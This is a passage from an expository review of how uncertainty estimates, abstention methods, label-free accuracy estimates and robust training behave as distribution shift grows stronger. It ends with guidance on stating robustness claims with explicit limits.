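Soft shift leaves some training examples in every region where the model will be used. Under hard shift, the model must predict where it has no training examples, or the relation it learned has changed, so the result depends on what each method does outside its data. On a dataset of simulated buildings, models trained on designs with glazing areas of up to 25% predicted heating load at 40%. The true average at 40% was 25.4 kWh per square metre. A forest of decision trees predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25%, because trees predict a constant beyond their last split. Its intervals came from the same trees and covered only 2% of the test points. Conformal widening hardly helped, because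 it uses errors from the region where the trees were accurate.

A Gaussian process gives wider prediction intervals for inputs farther from the training data, but these intervals can become too wide to be useful. On a ship-propulsion dataset, one version's intervals covered every test point but were twice as wide as the range of the target.

The winter sensor results show that an earlier test can give little warning of a drop in coverage. The conformal quantile trees had coverage between 93% and 97% on held-out hours from before December, but their monthly coverage from December to March was between 86% and 93%.

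### What carried over from soft to hard shift

The methods ranked in a fairly similar order by average coverage under soft and hard shift. For the 11 methods that always return an interval, the rank correlation calculated from the published averages is about 0.75, and the conformal Gaussian process ranks first under both shifts.

However, a method can raise its coverage just by widening its intervals, so Lawal and colleagues also used the Winkler score, which adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. By average rank on this score, NGBoost was the best of the 11 methods under soft shift and the worst under hard shift. Their statistical test found no systematic difference between the methods on any rung, including the one without shift. They conclude that rankings "dissolve" under hard shift, but with only seven datasets, the rankings may not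 have been clear even without shift.

Their result on improvements is clearer. They tuned each method's settings on training data only and compared the tuned version with the default. The table shows how well the gain on validation data predicted the gain on test data across 280 comparisons.

| Test | Rank correlation of gains | Tuned version better |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
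| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

The settings still mattered a lot under hard shift. For example, choosing the Gaussian process's kernel, which controls how smooth the predicted function is, on training data raised the conformal version's coverage from 25% to 72% on the buildings but lowered it from 100% to 54% on ship propulsion. Validation data from the familiar range can't show whether coverage will rise or fall. Even under soft shift, the correlation was 0.40, so a validation gain is only a moderate guide, and the 280 comparisons share seven datasets, so they carry less information than 280 independent comparisons would.

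A ranking made under a substantial shift can still be informative about a stronger one. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added artificial cloud to satellite images at five severities and ranked 16 pretrained image models by calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The ranking at severity 5 was almost unrelated to the ranking on clean images (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.04) but agreed much better with the ranking at severity 3 ($\tau$ of 0.72).

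### Refusing to answer

A system can also abstain when an input is too unfamiliar. The twelfth method in the engineering study does this. It gives each labelled calibration point a weight $w$, which is high if similar inputs are more common in deployment than in training. The new input $x$ has a weight too, and since nobody knows the error there, the method treats it as infinitely large. With $n$ calibration points, it abstains when

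$$\frac{w(x)}{w(x_1) + \dots + w(x_n) + w(x)} > 0.05,$$

because no finite interval can then account for 95% of the total weight. If every calibration point has weight 1 and the new input has weight 10, the method needs at least 190 calibration points to return an interval.

| Dataset, hard shift | Abstained | Coverage when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 97% | 67% |
| Power plant | 95% | 93% |
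| Jet engines | 37% | 97% |
| Winter air sensor | 68% | 95% |
| Buildings, yachts, ship propulsion | 100% | no answers |

On average, the method abstained on 85% of hard-shift points. Abstaining is sensible where there are no training data, but it leaves an engineer without a prediction in most of the cases that matter. Someone then has to take a measurement, apply a safety margin or decide another way.

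The method also abstained on 76% of the yacht data and 54% of the building data under soft shift, where training examples did exist. When Lawal and colleagues replaced the estimated weights with exact ones, it abstained slightly more often, so the main problem was too few relevant calibration points.

A method that abstains often can still be wrong when it does answer. On the concrete data, the method returned about eight intervals per run, and a third of them missed the true value. Its intervals remained reliable on the engine and air-sensor data, but this wasn't guaranteed, because the method gives ordinary weights to inputs that look familiar even if the correct answers for them have changed.

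Classifiers usually abstain when their confidence is low, which helps only if confidence falls along with accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, the models that Lehmann and colleagues tested were right 15% of the time on average and remained overconfident. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers would have raised accuracy to at most 16.7%, even if all of those answers were wrong. The share of answers withheld has to grow with the shift, and a fixed confidence threshold can't achieve this if the model stays confident.

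Other studies found the same weakness. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that, as image corruption became more severe, the accuracy of classifiers that can abstain fell further below what it would have been if they had chosen perfectly when to abstain. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Gemini's confidence changed only modestly when the researchers gave it a third as many video frames.

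Training a model to decide when to abstain may help. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) set two abstention rules so that each accepted 70% of ordinary inputs, then applied them to unusual ones. Abstention rose by a median of 19 percentage points with a learned rule and by 5 points with a limit on interval width. The test did not grade the shifts by strength, so it can't show whether this advantage grows as shifts get stronger.

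According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), theoretical hardness results imply that a guarantee under distribution shift needs either assumptions about the shift or permission not to act on some inputs. A guarantee that covers every shift can't make such assumptions, so it needs that permission.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled data from a strong shift can be much cheaper than labelled data. For example, a car can record pictures in a blizzard long before anyone labels the vehicles in them. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data using the agreement between two models, which is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer.

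They plotted the OOD agreement of many pairs of neural networks against their ID agreement, on the probit scale. When the networks' accuracies lay close to a line, so did their agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can therefore fit a slope $\hat a$ and an intercept $\hat b$ to the agreements, which needs no labels, and estimate

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \hat b.$$

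For fog on CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 90% ID accuracy, it predicts 81% accuracy in fog, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

The method works only when the accuracies follow a line. Developers can't check this directly without labels, but they can check whether the agreements follow one. The last column of the table shows the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version of the estimate.

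| Shift | $R^2$, accuracies | $R^2$, agreements | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photos) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour images) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

The check correctly flags the two shifts with the largest errors. It is less helpful for CIFAR-10.2, where both fits are excellent but the agreement line is steeper than the accuracy line. That difference can't be detected without labels. The check also relies on the two lines matching, a pattern seen in experiments that Baek and colleagues found only for neural networks and not for other models such as random forests.

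*ODP-Bench* tested how well ten label-free estimates rank models and found that they can fail badly. Agreement had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C but −0.637 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank worse models higher. Three of the datasets test models on a group for which a cue from training is misleading, such as blond men when most blond people in the training pictures were women. On each of these three, at most one of the ten estimates had a correlation above 0.7.

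Shift strength only partly explains how reliable these estimates are. One estimate, based on how often a model keeps its answer after a small change to the input, became less reliable as corruption grew more severe. Yet agreement still had a correlation of 0.933 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Misleading cues seem to be a bigger problem. For example, models that have all learned to associate blond hair with women can confidently agree on the same wrong answer.

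No method that estimates accuracy without labels can be right under every shift. Suppose two hospitals have identical scans but different correct diagnoses, perhaps because a new disease at one of them produces the same signs. A method that uses only the scans gives the same estimate for both hospitals, so it must be wrong about at least one if the model's accuracy differs between them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for models that return a set of possible answers. Most estimators therefore assume that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out.

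Such estimates can still work well in a narrow setting. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most of one method's estimates stayed within 0.1 of the true error rate as the shift grew. But all these methods need inputs from the strong shift itself, so they can't support a claim about blizzards, for example, until someone has recorded data in one.

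### Signals available before the shift

Developers can also look for warning signs in the model itself. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested many quantities computed from ordinary CIFAR-10 data to see whether they could identify networks with a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. One was sharpness, which measures how much a network's training error rises when its weights change slightly.

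Measures that tracked the gap on clean images did not reliably track it on corrupted ones. The researchers then used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 groups, and scored the choice from 0 (the smallest gap in the group) to 1 (the largest). The best measure, a version of sharpness, averaged 0.132, compared with 0.178 for accuracy on clean validation images and 0.394 for random choice. The intervals for sharpness and clean accuracy overlap widely, so sharpness may have no advantage.

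As in TableShift, a small gap doesn't always mean high accuracy. This matters less in the main comparison, which kept only networks with very low training error. Nakai and colleagues chose that cut-off after the fact, and removing it changed some comparisons between types of measure. They tested only three small architectures, so the results are a weak basis for predicting how well a modern model would perform under stronger corruption.

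### When the kind of shift is known but its strength is not

Sometimes a developer knows what will change but can only guess how much, as when a shop expects demand to rise next year. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compared two ways of training a model for an assumed strength of shift.

*Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance $r$ of the training data. *Robust satisficing* sets an acceptable loss and then minimises how quickly the loss can exceed it as the distribution moves away. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance to the true deployment distribution, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which a change in the data can raise the loss. Apart from terms that both methods share or that shrink with more data, the limits on their extra loss are

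$$L\,\max(d-r,\,0) + \text{penalty}(r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad k\,d + \epsilon.$$

Here $k$ is the rate that satisficing achieves, which is at most $L$, and $\epsilon$ is the extra training loss it allows in exchange.

If the assumed strength is far too low, satisficing has the better limit. Robust optimisation protects only up to $r$, and beyond that its limit grows at the full rate $L$, while satisficing reduces the rate to $k$ over the whole distance. With $k = 0.4L$, satisficing has the advantage when the assumed distance is less than 60% of the true one. If the assumed strength is right or too high, robust optimisation covers the whole shift, so the first term of its limit is zero. But it also has a larger penalty for guarding against shifts that do not happen, so we can't tell from the theory which method is better.

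In one of the paper's examples, this protection leads to a higher loss under mild shift. A decision $x$ between 0 and 1 has the loss $|1 - xz|$, and $z$ is always 1 in training. Ordinary training gives $x = 1$, while satisficing with an accepted training loss of 0.6 gives $x = 0.4$.

| $z$ in deployment | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, ordinary training | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Loss, satisficing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

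The curves cross at about 1.43. A developer who tested only up to 1.25 would reject the decision that is far better at 2 and 4. If $z$ fell to 0.5 instead, ordinary training would be better, with a loss of 0.5 compared with 0.8.

The limits do not determine which method has the lower actual loss, so the researchers also simulated ten shops that order stock before demand rises. When the assumed rise was too small, both robust methods generally cost less than ordinary training, and satisficing was cheapest when the assumption was far too low. When the assumed rise was too large and stock was cheap, robust optimisation ordered so much that it cost more than ordinary training, though it could do better than satisficing if stock was expensive. Planning for the strongest imaginable shift is therefore not automatically the safe choice, and the same applies to the penalty in anchor regression. These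 results come from inventory problems, and nobody knows how closely neural networks would follow the same pattern.

### Stating a claim with limits

A claim that a model is robust can be checked only if it states the kind of shift, its strength and the minimum acceptable accuracy. For example, suppose a developer tests a vehicle detector on 1,000 images at each of four fog levels and requires at least 80% accuracy.

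| Fog level | Measured accuracy | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 91% | 89.0% |
| 3 | 86% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81% | 78.2% |

Each lower limit is 2.24 standard errors below the measured accuracy. This keeps the chance that any of the four limits is too high to about 5%. If $\ell(j)$ is the lower limit at level $j$ and $a$ is the required accuracy, the claim can extend to

$$s_{\max} = \max\{\,s : \ell(j) \ge a \text{ for every tested level } j \le s\,\},$$

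which is level 3. The measured accuracy at level 4 is above 80%, but the test is too small to establish that the true accuracy is. The developer could then write:

> On daytime road images with simulated fog, the detector meets the 80% requirement at levels 1, 2 and 3 (95% confidence for all levels together). It has not been shown to meet the requirement at level 4, and level 5 is untested. Above level 3, the car slows down and prompts the driver to take over.

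Publishing the whole curve lets users with stricter requirements find their own limits. Someone who needs 85%, for example, would have to stop at level 2. Reporting failure points, the strengths at which a model first gets each image wrong, could also show how abruptly the errors begin.

The claim doesn't strictly cover fog between the tested levels, because accuracy can dip and recover, as it did with glass blur. A proven adversarial radius, by contrast, covers every smaller perturbation. Extending the claim to level 5 by continuing the curve's slope would require an explicit assumption about the curve's shape.

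The intervals also account only for random variation in which similar images were sampled, so they might not hold on a new road if all 1,000 images came from a few drives, as in DRIVE-C. Lawal and colleagues found a related effect with the jet engines, where coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points and the intervals narrowed when the calibration data included engines the model had already trained on. A developer should therefore split the data by road, engine or hospital, and report the worst group's accuracy along with the average.

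The fallback has to be tested too. The car can slow down above level 3 only if it can measure fog, so the developer has to check how often the car mistakes level 4 for level 3. If the detector abstains instead, the report should give the share of refusals at each level and the number and accuracy of the remaining answers. Without the number of answers, a reader couldn't tell that a coverage figure like the one for concrete is based on about eight answers per run.

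A few labelled examples collected after deployment can show whether the limit still holds. In the engineering study, methods whose prediction errors grew more also lost more coverage (rank correlation 0.74), so a rise in error is a useful early warning. To extend the range, Lawal and colleagues recommend taking new measurements in the harsher conditions or using physical knowledge that constrains the answer there.

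A claim that one detector is better than another also needs an interval for the difference in accuracy at each level. If detector A is clearly ahead at levels 1 and 2 but the interval at level 3 includes zero, the developer can claim a lead only up to level 2. Anyone who expects thicker fog should test both detectors in it before choosing one.
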